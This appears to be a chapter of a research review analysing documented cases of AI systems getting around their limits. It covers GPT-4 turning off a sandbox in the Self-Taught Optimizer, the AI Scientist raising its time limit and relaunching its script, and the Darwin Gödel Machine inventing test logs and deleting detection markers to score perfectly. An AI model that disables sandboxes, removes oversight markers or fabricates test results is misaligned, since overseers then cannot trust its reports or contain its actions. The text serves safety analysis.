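For the sandbox experiment, Zelikman and colleagues changed the seed improver to score each candidate with the setting `use_sandbox=True`. They also changed the description of the meta-utility to say clearly that generated code should run in a sandbox. They then asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to each generate 10,000 independent improvements of this seed.

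In a second condition, the line with the setting ended with a comment containing an instruction not to change it. The comment gave no reason, and nothing in the seed explained what the sandbox protected.

Zelikman and colleagues counted a resulting program as "unsandboxed" if its text contained either `use_sandbox=False` or `exec(`, which Python programs use to run text as code. They did not run any of the programs. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

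| Model | Unsandboxed, no warning | Unsandboxed, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42% (0.31% to 0.57%) | 0.46% (0.35% to 0.61%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12% (0.07% to 0.21%) | 0.17% (0.11% to 0.27%) |

Of GPT-4's 10,000 proposals in each condition, 42 contained at least one of the two strings without the warning and 46 did with it, or roughly one in 230. These samples are enough to show that the tendency is real under this prompt, but weak. Even a rare proposal has many chances to appear in a long run, however.

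GPT-4 had 3.5 times as many matches as GPT-3.5 without the warning and 2.7 times as many with it. These gaps are too large to be chance, but they could reflect larger edits by GPT-4 rather than a weaker disposition to keep the sandbox. Zelikman and colleagues describe GPT-3.5's implementations as often overly simplistic, and a model that rewrites more of a program has more opportunities to change any given line. They did not adjust the counts for the size of the edits.

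### What the warning did

Since the rate with the warning is slightly higher, it is tempting to conclude that telling GPT-4 not to touch the setting made it more likely to do so. The experiment doesn't show this. For GPT-4, the difference is 0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of

√[(0.0042 × 0.9958 + 0.0046 × 0.9954) / 10,000] ≈ 0.00094, or 0.094 percentage points.

That gives a 95% interval of about −0.14 to +0.22 percentage points. Zelikman and colleagues also found no significant difference for either model in their own test. Together, the two models had 63 matches with the warning and 54 without, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time.

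The interval is more useful as a limit on how much the warning could have reduced the rate. At its lower end, the warning would have cut GPT-4's rate by a third, from 0.42% to 0.28%. A larger reduction in the number of matches is therefore unlikely, so by this count a plain instruction on the relevant line didn't remove most of the problem.

But the count combines two kinds of match, changes to the `use_sandbox` setting and uses of `exec`, and the warning was only against changing the setting. Zelikman and colleagues report only the combined figures. Suppose half of the 42 matches without the warning came from `exec`, and the warning had no effect on those. That leaves 21 programs that changed the setting. A fall of 14, the largest the interval allows, would then mean the warning prevented two-thirds of those changes. So the experiment can't rule out that the warning worked fairly well against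 changes to `use_sandbox`.

### What the string search can miss

A program that contains `exec(` may be harmless, since it might use the function on safe code, define it without calling it, or only mention it in a comment. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the matched code might never run, but argue that including it at all goes against good safety practice. The matches are unlikely to be the result of simple copying. The usual description of the utility function contains an `exec` command, but for this experiment the researchers had replaced it with a function that takes the sandbox setting.

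The search can also miss real cases. A program could turn the sandbox off by writing the same setting with spaces around the equals sign, or by storing "False" in a variable and passing that. It could also run code through some other Python function. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 0.42%, and the confidence intervals account only for sampling error in how often two strings appear. Reading the 117 matched programs and classifying them by what they did would have identified the false positives, and reading a random sample of the others would have given some idea of how many cases the search missed.

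### The reason GPT-4 gave

Zelikman and colleagues read the plans that came with the generated code and found nothing explicitly malicious. In all the comments about removing the sandbox, the stated reason was efficiency or something similar. In one example, GPT-4 switched the setting to "False" and replaced the warning with a comment about using a "more efficient scoring mechanism".

In another example, GPT-4 proposed ranking all the candidates outside the sandbox first, then running only the best few inside it, to save computation. The line that runs them inside the sandbox still has the setting switched on and the comment saying not to change it. Zelikman and colleagues point out that this provides no security, because any harmful program would already have run outside the sandbox. It could have deleted files before the sandboxed test began.

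This program makes much more sense if GPT-4 treated the sandbox as a slow, careful way of scoring, to be saved for the final candidates, than if it was trying to escape. An escape attempt would have had no need to keep the sandbox for those candidates. This is a fairly pure case of careless optimization, since the program follows the instruction as written but defeats its purpose, which GPT-4 apparently didn't take into account.

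The stated reasons may not show why the model made the changes. A model writes its output in order, so a comment at the end of a line comes after the change it explains and may just be a plausible thing to write there. The plan in the second example is somewhat better evidence, because the seed prompt asks the model to propose an idea and then implement it, so the plan came before the code and could have influenced it. Zelikman and colleagues are cautious about drawing stronger conclusions and say that a model's "intent" is ill-defined.

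Of the four explanations for a scaffold edit, future-shaping has the least support here. The prompt contained a request for one better program and no sign that GPT-4 would have successors to influence. Plain error explains some matches but not the ones with a stated plan. Score-seeking fits those best, though GPT-4 never saw a score in this experiment. It could only have been acting on an expectation, presumably acquired in training, that the change would help.

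A tendency to loosen limits is harder to rule out. Removing a sandbox can plausibly save time, so GPT-4 might have written the same line whether it was optimizing for efficiency or tending to avoid restrictions. It would have helped to compare how often it disabled the sandbox with how often it disabled a harmless setting, such as detailed progress messages. If the rates were similar, there would be no reason to think it treated the sandbox specially. The prompt also encouraged change in general by requiring an improvement that was "novel and non-trivial".

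### Whether anyone has repeated the count

No published study appears to have repeated this measurement with a model from 2025 or 2026. Several recent projects come close, but none reports a comparable rate.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can also edit its own prompts and tools, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 doing the research. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape a sandbox or read hidden test data, and he contrasts this directly with the Self-Taught Optimizer work. He adds that this isn't a measured rate, because there was no systematic audit. The agents did exploit lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single iteration, and openly said so in two of those cases. The exploits occurred in attempts to solve research problems, not in edits to the agents' own scaffold.

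*Mendel Gödel Machine* reports no dedicated safety audit of its evolved agents, which ran in isolated containers without network access. *RSIGym* (2026), which provides an environment for testing recursive self-improvement, describes one incident in which an agent working on a model's training data tried to direct an evaluation job to an address inside its own sandbox, where it could have recorded the incoming requests. The network rules blocked the attempt, and the agent then created synthetic tasks instead. A single incident can show that a current agent will try something like this, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents do so.

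*ClawsBench* (2026) tested office-work agents in simulated workspaces and found no successful sandbox bypass in 7,224 trials, though some agents attempted one. That result depends on how strong the sandbox was as well as on what the agents tried to do, whereas Zelikman and colleagues counted proposals before any sandbox could stop them. The *ClawsBench* agents also weren't editing their own scaffolds. Wang and colleagues do audit edits from real self-improvement runs, but those edits come out of a loop, so they don't show how often a model proposes them from a fixed prompt.

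The experiment would be easy to repeat, since it needs 10,000 short programs and a text search, and Zelikman and colleagues have released their code. They noted that GPT-4's ways of disabling the sandbox were simplistic and easy to detect. The search would probably need replacing, though, because a more capable model could disable the sandbox without writing either of the two strings.

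## Extended time limits and self-relaunching in the AI Scientist

Some of the most widely repeated stories about AI systems loosening their own limits come from the AI Scientist, an automated research system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in August 2024 with collaborators at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The model tried to raise a limit that people had set on how long its experiments could run. Soon after the release, news sites wrote that it had rewritten its own code to get more time, but it could edit only an experiment file, not its own scaffold.

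### How the system runs an experiment

The AI Scientist starts from a template, a small set of working files written by people (Lu, Lu et al., *The AI Scientist*, 2024). One template trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare, which takes a few minutes. The system comes up with a research idea, then carries it out by editing a file called experiment.py with Aider, an open-source coding assistant that can run on various language models.

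A separate program, the runner, executes this file. The model then receives the results, takes notes and edits the file for the next experiment, up to five times. If an experiment crashes or takes too long, the system returns the error to Aider, which can fix the code and try again up to four times.

When an experiment exceeds its time limit, the model receives an error and a request to fix the code. At this stage, the model only has to get the experiment to finish, and the system doesn't use a score to choose which edits to keep.

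### The three incidents

In one run, the model added a line to experiment.py that started experiment.py again. Each new copy ran the same line, so the number of Python processes kept growing until a person intervened. The line used the Python function `os.system`, which runs a command and waits for it to finish, so each copy would have stayed open while the next one ran.

In another run, the model changed the file so that it saved a checkpoint, a copy of the neural network being trained, after every update. The checkpoints filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

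In the third incident, which happened more than once, experiments exceeded the time limit and the model tried to raise the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In the example that Sakana AI published, the model wrote in its plan that run 2 had timed out after 7,200 seconds, and it proposed changing experiment.py to increase the limit or add timeout handling.

In the first incident, the script that relaunched itself was a training script for a small neural network. It didn't start another copy of the AI Scientist or of the language model that wrote the relaunch code. The checkpoints were also copies of the small network. Neither edit could have helped the language model persist or spread, so the edits provide little evidence of future-shaping.

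Lu and colleagues don't say how often the AI Scientist extended its time limits or relaunched itself, or which model was running when it did. They tested four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3.1 405B) on three templates, and 317 of the 616 ideas got through their experiments. Since each idea allowed several experiments and several repairs, the models must have made many edits. A handful of bad edits could reflect a very weak tendency, or a stronger one that rarely appeared because few experiments ran out of time.

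The same repair process also produced edits that the researchers liked. They had forgotten to create a results folder in one template, and every run that produced a paper from that template had found and fixed the resulting error. In both cases the model met an error and changed the code that seemed to cause it. It apparently didn't distinguish between a folder left out by mistake and a time limit set on purpose.

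### From the experiment file to "its own code"

In the paper, Lu and colleagues wrote that the system tried to "edit the code to extend the time limit arbitrarily", and they specified that the relaunching code was in the experiment file. But in a blog post about the release, under the heading "Bloopers", Sakana AI wrote that the system "simply tried to modify its own code to extend the timeout period", and described it as "modifying and launching its own execution script". The company left out the terabyte of checkpoints, which would have been harder to present as an attempt to get around a limit.

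"Its own code" can mean code the model has written or the code that makes up the system. The first meaning more or less fits experiment.py, which the model had been rewriting, but most readers would assume the second. hi-tech.ua's *The AI model arbitrarily changed its code* (2024) described "unexpected self-editing abilities". Talk Android's *AI stuns researchers by rewriting its own code to overcome limitations* said the system was modifying "its own underlying code", which can only mean the second. The journalists dramatized the story somewhat, but the confusion began with the company's description.

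### The alarmed reading

In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) saw the incidents as a small example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as money or computing power, because these are useful for almost anything. He summed up the three incidents as "More compute, more storage, more copies of itself", all to write a research paper.

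Mowshowitz didn't think the AI Scientist was dangerous. He called the episode a toy example and was glad to have a harmless case that foreshadowed real problems. He criticized the researchers for letting a model write and run code without a proper sandbox.

The post also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who was more cautious about the theory. He thought that whether the timeout edit counted as instrumental convergence depended largely on how well the model understood what it was doing. He also worried that people who get used to working with few safeguards may find them very hard to add later, as happened with computer security.

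Of the three incidents, only the timeout edit fits instrumental convergence at all well, because a longer limit would have helped the experiment finish. The checkpoints used up storage without helping the experiment, and an agent that valued storage would have had a reason to keep it free. The relaunch started new copies of the experiment script, but an agent trying to preserve itself would have had a reason to copy the agent.

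### What nostalgebraist found in the code

The most detailed examination of the incidents is a comment on Mowshowitz's post, in which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compares Sakana's screenshots with the code and prompts the company released.

The model appears to have edited experiment.py, the file it was instructed to edit, and not the runner, which is part of the AI Scientist itself. In the screenshot, the code that enforces the time limit compares the clock with a variable called `og_t0`. The released runner enforces its limit in a completely different way. The released experiment templates have no time limit, but they do contain timing code with a variable of that name. Nostalgebraist concluded that an earlier template had probably included a limit in experiment.py and that the model had changed it there. The plan in the screenshot supports this, since it lists experiment.py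 as the file to modify.

Nostalgebraist then looked for a rule against changing the timeout and found none. Neither the released prompts nor the text that Aider adds to them mentions a timeout or explains that some of the code belongs to the experiment and some to the program that runs it. The model therefore had no indication that the limit differed from the other settings in the file.

The relaunch has an even simpler explanation. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that after each change "we will run the command", followed by the command that starts experiment.py, and insisted in capital letters that the proposed change must use this command format. They meant that the edited file had to work when the runner started it with that command, but a model could easily think that its change should include running the command. According to the screenshot, the model added the line so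 that the next experiment would start automatically when the current one finished, as one would expect if it thought starting the experiments was its job.

Finally, nostalgebraist pointed out that the AI Scientist couldn't have broken out of a sandbox, because there wasn't one. Lu and colleagues wrote that their code had "minimal direct sandboxing". Nostalgebraist thought the model had simply wasted time and storage on the checkpoints.

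The explanation of the relaunch seems very likely to be right. It accounts for the model's stated reason and the endless loop without assuming that the model had any goal beyond finishing its assigned experiments. The argument about the timeout is also good, but it depends on code that nobody outside the project has seen.

### What remains unsettled

The screenshots don't match any of the experiment logs that Sakana released, and the timeout code they show seems to come from an earlier version of the system. That version may have had a comment next to the limit telling the model not to change it, or its prompts may have contained a warning that was removed before the release. Nostalgebraist acknowledged the first possibility and opened an issue on the project's GitHub page asking for clarification.

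The closest thing to a reply came two years later. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 stories of AI systems behaving in surprising ways, including an account from the AI Scientist's creators, two of whom, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, also co-wrote the collection.

Dharna and colleagues report that the time limit was two hours and that the model raised it to four, so "arbitrarily" in the original paper may have been a little strong. They also confirm that the line that caused the relaunching was in the experiment script, but they repeat the description of the system modifying its own execution script. They don't say whether anything told the model not to change the limit, which matters most for interpreting the edit.

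The two accounts conflict about sandboxing. The creators now say that the system ran code "within a controlled sandbox", but the 2024 paper recommended strict sandboxing as something users should add. The paper is probably more reliable here because it was written closer to the events. Its account also fits the incidents better, since a well-configured sandbox would normally limit storage and the number of processes, and the AI Scientist filled nearly a terabyte and needed a person to stop its processes.

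The creators also call the edits "sneaky", but in the published plan the model openly wrote that the run had timed out and that one solution was to increase the limit. A model trying to get extra time without anyone noticing would have had little reason to write this in a plan the researchers could read.

Another story in the collection describes a clearer violation. FunSearch is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and a separate evaluator checks their output against a correct answer. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, says the system found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier. That program interfered with the evaluator itself, whereas the AI Scientist's edits, as far as anyone can tell, stayed within the file the model was supposed to change.

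### The junior engineer

Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post compared the AI Scientist to a junior engineer. Inexperienced programmers sometimes deal with a failing test by increasing its timeout or changing what it checks. They think their job is to make the test pass, when the test is only there to show that the code works. They usually aren't trying to deceive anyone. The commenter thought the AI Scientist's explanations of its edits seemed to reflect a similarly shallow understanding.

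The programmer Jimmy Koppel reached a similar conclusion, which Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*. Aider shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. Koppel argued that if the error is a timeout, nobody should be surprised when the model removes the time limit. Alexander agreed that it was "not literally false" to say the system had edited its own code to remove its limitations, but thought this was much less exciting than it sounded.

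The commenter who made the comparison also gave the best reply to it, which is that in a sense it doesn't matter why a system gets around its constraints. A system that treats a limit set by people as an obstacle to a passing result will behave badly whether or not it understands what the limit is for. A junior engineer can do a lot of damage without bad intentions, and an AI system may work faster and with less supervision.

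This is a good argument about safety, and a reason not to rely on a model's judgment to protect a limit. It is less convincing about this model's disposition, because it depends on the model having been able to recognize that people set the limit for a reason. If the line in experiment.py had no comment and no prompt mentioned it, the two-hour limit might have looked like a guess that turned out to be too low, and researchers often change such settings in their own experiments. A careful assistant might have asked first, but the AI Scientist had no one to ask.

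If a comment told the model to leave the limit alone, the edit looks more like GPT-4's edits in the Self-Taught Optimizer experiment, where GPT-4 sometimes turned off a sandbox despite a warning on the same line. The edit would then be at least careless optimization. It still wouldn't show that the model tends to loosen limits for the sake of loosening them, because that would require seeing what it did with limits that weren't in its way.

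Lu and colleagues found that a plain instruction could change a related behavior. An early version of the writing prompt told the AI Scientist always to include ablation studies, and when it hadn't run any, it sometimes made up an entire table of results. They say they solved this by telling it to include only results it had directly observed. Here too, the model had apparently been trying to satisfy a request it couldn't satisfy honestly. The researchers don't report trying a similar instruction for the time limit, so it is unclear whether one sentence in the prompt would have been enough.

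Some of the system's less famous faults were closer to reward hacking than the timeout edit was. On the template that trains a small language model, a few of its ideas leaked information about upcoming text into the predictions, so the network scored better without getting better at predicting. The timeout edit would only have given the same experiment two more hours to finish. The leak got much less attention, presumably because it sounds like an ordinary programming mistake, which it may well have been.

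Alexander also worried about how easily people explain such episodes away. For years, people said an AI editing its own code to remove restrictions would signal serious danger. When something similar happened, it turned out to be a predictable result of the system's setup. Alexander suspected every future case would look just as predictable once people understood the details, so nothing would ever seem alarming after a real AI had done it.

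He is right that a mundane explanation doesn't make a behavior safe, since even a dangerous action could be explained by prompts and training. But the details here also show that the system didn't modify its own scaffold, copy itself or escape from a sandbox, which were the parts of the story that people had found alarming.

### What would have prevented the incidents

Lu and colleagues recommended running the AI Scientist in a container, restricting its internet access and limiting its storage. A storage limit would have stopped the checkpoints early, and a container with a cap on processes would have limited the relaunching. Neither would have protected a time limit inside experiment.py, because the model has to edit that file to do its work.

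The released version puts the limit in the runner, so changing experiment.py in the way shown in the screenshot would no longer affect it. The model isn't given the runner's code to edit, but without a sandbox, a program started from experiment.py could presumably still change the runner's files or leave a process running after the limit. Protecting the limit properly therefore requires a sandbox as well.

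The 2025 version of the AI Scientist dropped the human-written templates, so the model writes the experiment code from scratch. The 2026 *Nature* paper, announced in UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), covers the system both with and without templates. Without a template, any time limit in the experiment code would be the model's own choice, and a limit set by people would have to be somewhere else. If a model searched for that limit and changed it, a confusing template could not explain the change.

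## Invented test results and deleted markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The AI Scientist's timeout edit is hard to interpret because nobody outside the project knows whether an instruction protected the limit. In an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, however, the researchers told the system not to change certain markers in its logs. One version of the agent removed them anyway, which stopped a check on its behavior from working and earned it a perfect score.

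The invented test log and the deleted markers came from separate episodes, though people often merge them into one story about an AI that forged its test results and then destroyed the evidence. The model wrote a log of tests it had never run while working on somebody else's software, and no part of the agent's own code changed. The markers were deleted later, in an experiment the researchers had set up to see whether the system could fix its own tendency to invent logs.

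### A log of tests that never ran

The scaffold runs a command only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agent, requests it in a set format. The scaffold then adds the output to the context, the text the model reads before its next step. Zhang and colleagues found that when the context became very long, the model tended to write both the request and the output as ordinary text. The scaffold didn't recognize this as a request, so no command ran. But the invented output stayed in the context, where it looked much like a real result.

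In the published example, the agent was working on a problem in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The invented log includes the folder where Django is installed, six tests marked as passed, and a total time of 0.001 seconds. The model then explained what each test had checked. It said the short time was expected because the tests only simulate the database program, and concluded that the problem was fixed and verified.

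This failure came from the frozen model and required no edit to the scaffold, so the model could have failed the same way in an agent that never rewrote itself.

The scaffold probably contributed, though. The invented text has separate labels for the tool's name, its input, its result and the model's response, and the agent's code in the later experiment recorded real tool calls under the same four labels. A model that has just read dozens of these records may continue the pattern by writing another, including the result that the tool should have supplied.

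Self-modification could have unintentionally changed how often the model invented logs. Some of the system's improvements lengthened the context by showing the model its earlier attempts at a task, which could have made invented logs more common. Others helped it manage long contexts, which could have made them less common.

### "Hallucinated", "faked" and "hacked"

Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination, the usual term for false statements that a language model presents as true. Sakana AI's announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, uses that word too. But it also describes a tendency to "pretend" to use tools, says that the system "faked a log", and gives this as an example of how the system "hacked its reward function".

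The word "faked" suggests that the model had some idea that the tests hadn't run and wrote the log to make it look as if they had. But Sakana AI also explains that the log became part of the system's context and the system later "mistakenly thought" its code had passed, so any deception mainly misled the agent itself.

"Hacked its reward function" is a poor description of the invented log. In the main SWE-bench experiment, an agent's score depended on private tests run separately on the code it submitted, so nothing the model wrote about its own testing could change the results. The invented log probably made a good score less likely, because an agent that believes its code works has no reason to keep fixing it.

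The log might still suggest deception because all the tests passed and the model explained away the suspiciously short running time. The explanation is weak evidence, since the model also invented the time and could have written a longer one. The passing tests are stronger evidence, because a model that was only continuing a familiar pattern should sometimes invent failures, at least if real tests had failed earlier in its context.

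Zhang and colleagues don't say how often the model invented logs, or whether any of the invented logs showed a failure. If nearly all showed success, the model would seem to be biased toward results that let it finish, which would be more worrying than random invention. On the published evidence, inventing logs was an error, though a regular one with a known trigger.

### A score for not inventing tool calls

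For the marker experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept most of the set-up of their SWE-bench run but replaced the score so that the system would select agents that didn't invent tool calls. They ran the system for 150 iterations and tested each agent on only three tasks. They thought three would be enough because an agent that invented a tool call on one task would probably do so on others.

An agent's score was the average, over its three tasks, of

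a + b

where a runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the log contained an invented tool call. The other part, b, adds up to one more point if the agent used tools in all its calls to Claude, and it counts only when the log contained no invented tool calls. The maximum is therefore 2. Including b presumably stops an agent from earning full marks by avoiding tools altogether.

To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code write special pieces of text, called markers, into the log whenever it really used a tool. The log became part of the model's context, so the markers appeared there repeatedly. If the model then invented a tool call by imitating these records, it would copy the markers too. A checking function searched the model's own text for markers. Only the agent's code was supposed to write them, so any it found had to be imitations.

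This check works only as long as the agent's code keeps writing the markers. If a new version records tool calls in some other way, the model no longer sees the markers and may imitate the new format when it invents a tool call. The checking function searches for the old markers, finds none, and reports that the agent has invented nothing, whether or not it has.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking function from the agent while it modified itself. But the code that wrote the markers was in the agent's main file, which the agent could rewrite. The only protection they report for that code is the instruction not to change the markers.

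### Node 96 and node 114

The two best agents were node 96 and node 114. Node 96 scored 1.67 and, according to Zhang and colleagues, partly solved the problem without hacking. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls to make invented ones easier to recognize. Later agents in its lineage tried various remedies, such as deleting a tool call from the model's output when no tool had run.

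That remedy may be closer to hacking than it sounds, because it deletes the text that the checking function would search for markers. It could therefore raise the score even if the model kept inventing tool calls as often as before. It is still an improvement, because the false results no longer mislead the model's later steps, but the score doesn't measure that benefit, so someone has to read the code to find it.

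Node 114 reached the full score of 2.0 after only two modifications. The edit that produced this score changed how the agent recorded tool calls. The old code made separate entries for the tool's name, its input, its result and the model's response, each labelled with a marker. The new code combined the first three in one entry called "tool_invocation" and put the response in another called "tool_response". A code comment on the change reads "Use structured format instead of text markers". Zhang and colleagues report that node 114 had only bypassed the check without solving the underlying problem.

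Node 114 may have beaten node 96 by only one point on one task. If each part of the score was all or nothing, 1.67 must mean full marks on two tasks and one point on the third, since (2 + 2 + 1) / 3 ≈ 1.67.

With only three tasks, an agent could also do well by luck. One that invented a tool call on 30% of tasks, independently each time, would invent none in three tasks about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The researchers expected the failures to occur together, which would make three tasks more informative about whether an agent had the problem, but they don't report testing the best agents on more tasks.

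### The case for carelessness

The edit looks like routine tidying. Programmers often replace loose text labels with a structured record, and the new record still contained the tool's name, input, result and response, so a person reading the log could see as much as before. An edit meant to hide invented tool calls would probably have removed some of this information.

Removing the text labels may even have been a sincere attempt at the assigned problem, and a reasonable one if the model invents tool calls because it imitates those labels. The attempt failed, but a programmer who didn't know about the checking function might well have suggested the same change.

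The model also could not see the checking function, so if it was trying to raise its score, it could only guess that the edit would help. The function scored missing markers favorably. If it had instead required a marker for every real tool call, the same edit would have lowered the agent's score.

Damaging edits were common in this system. In the SWE-bench experiment, only 51.3% of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine generated could still do basic code editing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was therefore breaking its own agent in nearly half of its attempts, even though a broken agent was useless for the task. Over 150 iterations, it would not be surprising if one clumsy edit broke the markers in a way that produced a perfect score.

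### The case against it

The main evidence on the other side is that the researchers had told the system not to change the markers. The comment in the new code also shows that the model deliberately replaced the text markers with something else, rather than losing them by accident while rewriting a long file.

The instruction to leave the markers alone may also have revealed that a check existed. It suggests that something depends on the markers, and an agent working on the problem of invented tool calls might guess that they helped to detect such calls. Hiding the checking function would then have concealed only how the check worked.

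The paper doesn't give the instruction's wording or location, and both affect how much weight the instruction deserves. The model would be more likely to overlook a sentence near the start of a very long prompt than a comment beside the lines it rewrote, especially since it was already inventing tool calls when its context grew long.

The model might also have read the instruction narrowly and thought it was obeying. Zhang and colleagues describe the instruction as one not to change the special tokens, their term for the markers. The code changes they print replace the lines that used the markers but don't alter the text of any marker. One of GPT-4's proposals in the Self-Taught Optimizer experiment similarly followed the wording of the sandbox warning while defeating its purpose.

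Carelessness therefore seems the likelier explanation, though score-seeking remains possible. The model replaced something it had been explicitly told to leave alone, apparently because a different format seemed better and it could not see the reason for the rule. The episode is little evidence of a tendency to loosen limits for its own sake, because the edit earned points, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to influence later versions.

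In the main experiments, the system never chose an agent with a perfect score as a parent. If that rule also applied here, node 114 would have had no descendants, and the edit couldn't have spread far.

### Which model chose to remove them

Two models normally take part in each self-modification, so the edit may not be Claude's work alone. OpenAI's o1 diagnoses the problem and writes an issue report that suggests how to implement the change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then carries it out. Zhang and colleagues say the marker experiment used the same settings as the main experiments, apart from the number of tasks and the score.

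So o1 may have proposed a structured format, with Claude only doing as it was told, or o1 may have asked for better logging in general and Claude decided to drop the markers. The paper includes the code change but not the issue report that prompted it, and it doesn't specify which of the two models received the instruction to leave the markers alone. Claude didn't disobey anything if only o1 saw that instruction. If only Claude saw it, Claude may have had to choose between a general rule and a specific request that conflicted with it.

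In its announcement, Sakana AI attributes the deletion to the whole system, writing that "it removed the markers" despite the company's explicit instruction. That is a fair description of what the loop produced, but it doesn't identify which model made the choice, which readers need to know to understand how a particular model behaves.

Zhang and colleagues may already have published the answer, in the issue report for node 114. The description of their code release links to all the model output from the experiments shown in the paper, and the report should be in that output if it covers the marker experiment.

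With the logs, one could also compare how often the system broke the rule about markers with how often it broke rules unrelated to oversight. The standard diagnosis prompt contains several such rules, including bans on writing endless loops, installing packages directly, and building details of particular repositories into the agent. If the rates were similar, there would be no reason to think that the system treated the markers specially.

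### When the agent could see the check

Zhang and colleagues also report, in a single sentence, that hacking was more frequent when they didn't hide the checking functions from the agent. They don't give a rate for either condition, say how many runs they compared, or describe the other hacks. Sakana AI writes that the system removed the markers "in some cases", so there was probably more than one such edit, but the paper describes only node 114 in detail.

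This is the best evidence of score-seeking in the episode, because the model defeated the scoring code more often when it could read it, and so seems to have used what it read. An agent that was merely careless about logging formats should have broken the markers about equally often whether or not it could see the code.

However, if the agent could edit the functions once they were visible, it may also have had more ways to break the check by accident. A model that renames things, simplifies functions and reorganizes files will sometimes damage scoring code that it can edit. To test whether knowledge of the check or accidental damage explains the difference, researchers could let the agent read the functions but not edit them. If hacking was still more frequent than with hidden functions, knowledge of the check would be the likely cause.

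Seeing the tests doesn't always lead a model to hack them, either. In the main SWE-bench experiment, o1 saw the benchmark's private tests and could have proposed writing the answers to particular tasks into the agent. Zhang and colleagues read through logs and modifications and found no sign of this. But o1's prompt asked for general improvements, and it is hard to say how much that instruction explains the result.

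Node 114 defeated the checking function even though the agent couldn't see it, because the function relied on markers that the agent's own code had to write. The sandbox could instead have kept its own record of every command it ran, outside the agent's reach. A checker could then compare the tool calls in the model's text with that record, so changes to the agent's log wouldn't affect the result. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems include a similar safeguard, a component that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

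### What the researchers said about safety

The paper's safety section reports "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the generated agents and describes the modifications as "primarily focused on improving coding capabilities". This can be consistent with the appendix's account of node 114, since blinding a check in a sandboxed experiment did no harm outside it, and nothing shows that the model intended harm. The statement about harmful behavior may also refer mainly to the coding experiments, since the safety section discusses the marker experiment separately as a preliminary investigation.

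Sakana AI's announcement says its reviews found modifications "focused solely on improving coding capabilities". A few paragraphs later, it reports that the system removed the markers and describes this as "sabotaging" the detection function. The first statement can't be true if it covers every experiment. "Sabotaging" also implies an intention that the paper doesn't claim, since the paper says only that the edit was "effectively bypassing" the check.

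The paper explains node 114 through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This explanation doesn't rely on either model's motives. The loop was designed to raise a score that depended on markers, and one of the edits removed those markers.

Sakana AI says it could catch the change quickly because the archive preserves every version of the agent. The archive must have helped, but a perfect score after two modifications was also suspicious. An edit that defeated the check on only one of the three tasks would have looked like ordinary progress. The reviews of the coding experiments may also have missed such edits. A later audit by Wang and colleagues flagged possible tampering in 63.1% of the iterations in the system's main runs.

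In a warning published with their code, Zhang and colleagues say their system is highly unlikely to produce "overtly malicious" code with the models and settings they used, but that the code may still behave destructively because of limits in the models' "capability or alignment". Node 114 could be an example of either kind of limit.

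## How selection keeps, passes on or weeds out bad edits

After a model makes a bad edit, the loop may discard it or build dozens of later versions on top of it. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't let agents with perfect scores become parents, which may have kept the edit that removed its markers from being passed on. In loops without such a rule, a high score helps an edit survive. Bad edits in a final agent are therefore weak evidence that its model proposes them often.

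### How a rare edit becomes likely

Suppose that every change a model proposes has the same probability p of containing a certain bad edit, independently of the other changes. The chance that at least one of n proposals contains it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the Self-Taught Optimizer's sandbox experiment, 0.42% of GPT-4's proposals contained code that might avoid the sandbox. At that rate, the chance of at least one such proposal is about 29% in 80 proposals, the length of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main runs. The chance is 47% in 150 proposals, the length of the marker experiment, and more than 98% in 1,000.

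A very simple loop might collect 80 separate changes to one program and keep the version with the highest score. If the bad edit doesn't affect the score, the winning version contains it 0.42% of the time, like any other version. If the edit lowers the score, the winner contains it less often. But if the edit lifts a version above all the others, the winner contains it whenever any of the 80 versions does, which is 29% of the time. The edit is then 68 times as common among winners as among the model's proposals, even though the model hasn't changed.

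The 0.42% rate is only an illustration, since it comes from one prompt and a 2023 model, and in a real run the rate would shift as the agent rewrote its own prompts. If the rate were one in 10,000, the edit would have a 0.8% chance of appearing in a run of 80 proposals, but a 63% chance of appearing at least once if someone collected 10,000 proposals.

A stricter acceptance test helps, but keeping the risk of accepting a bad edit below 1% over 80 steps requires a chance below about one in 8,000 at each step. For a run with no planned end, any fixed chance above zero is too high, because the probability of accepting at least one bad edit approaches 100% as the steps add up.

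*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies this problem for systems that change their own parameters. Let δ_n be the chance that the acceptance test lets a dangerous change through at step n. To have some chance of never accepting one, the sum of the δ_n must be finite. If δ_n is 0.0042/n², for example, the sum stays below 0.7% however long the run lasts. A test that rejected everything would also meet this condition, so the paper adds a second, that the chances of accepting a good change at each step must sum to infinity. It proves that in some settings no test can meet both conditions, and describes others where one can.

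### The AI CUDA Engineer

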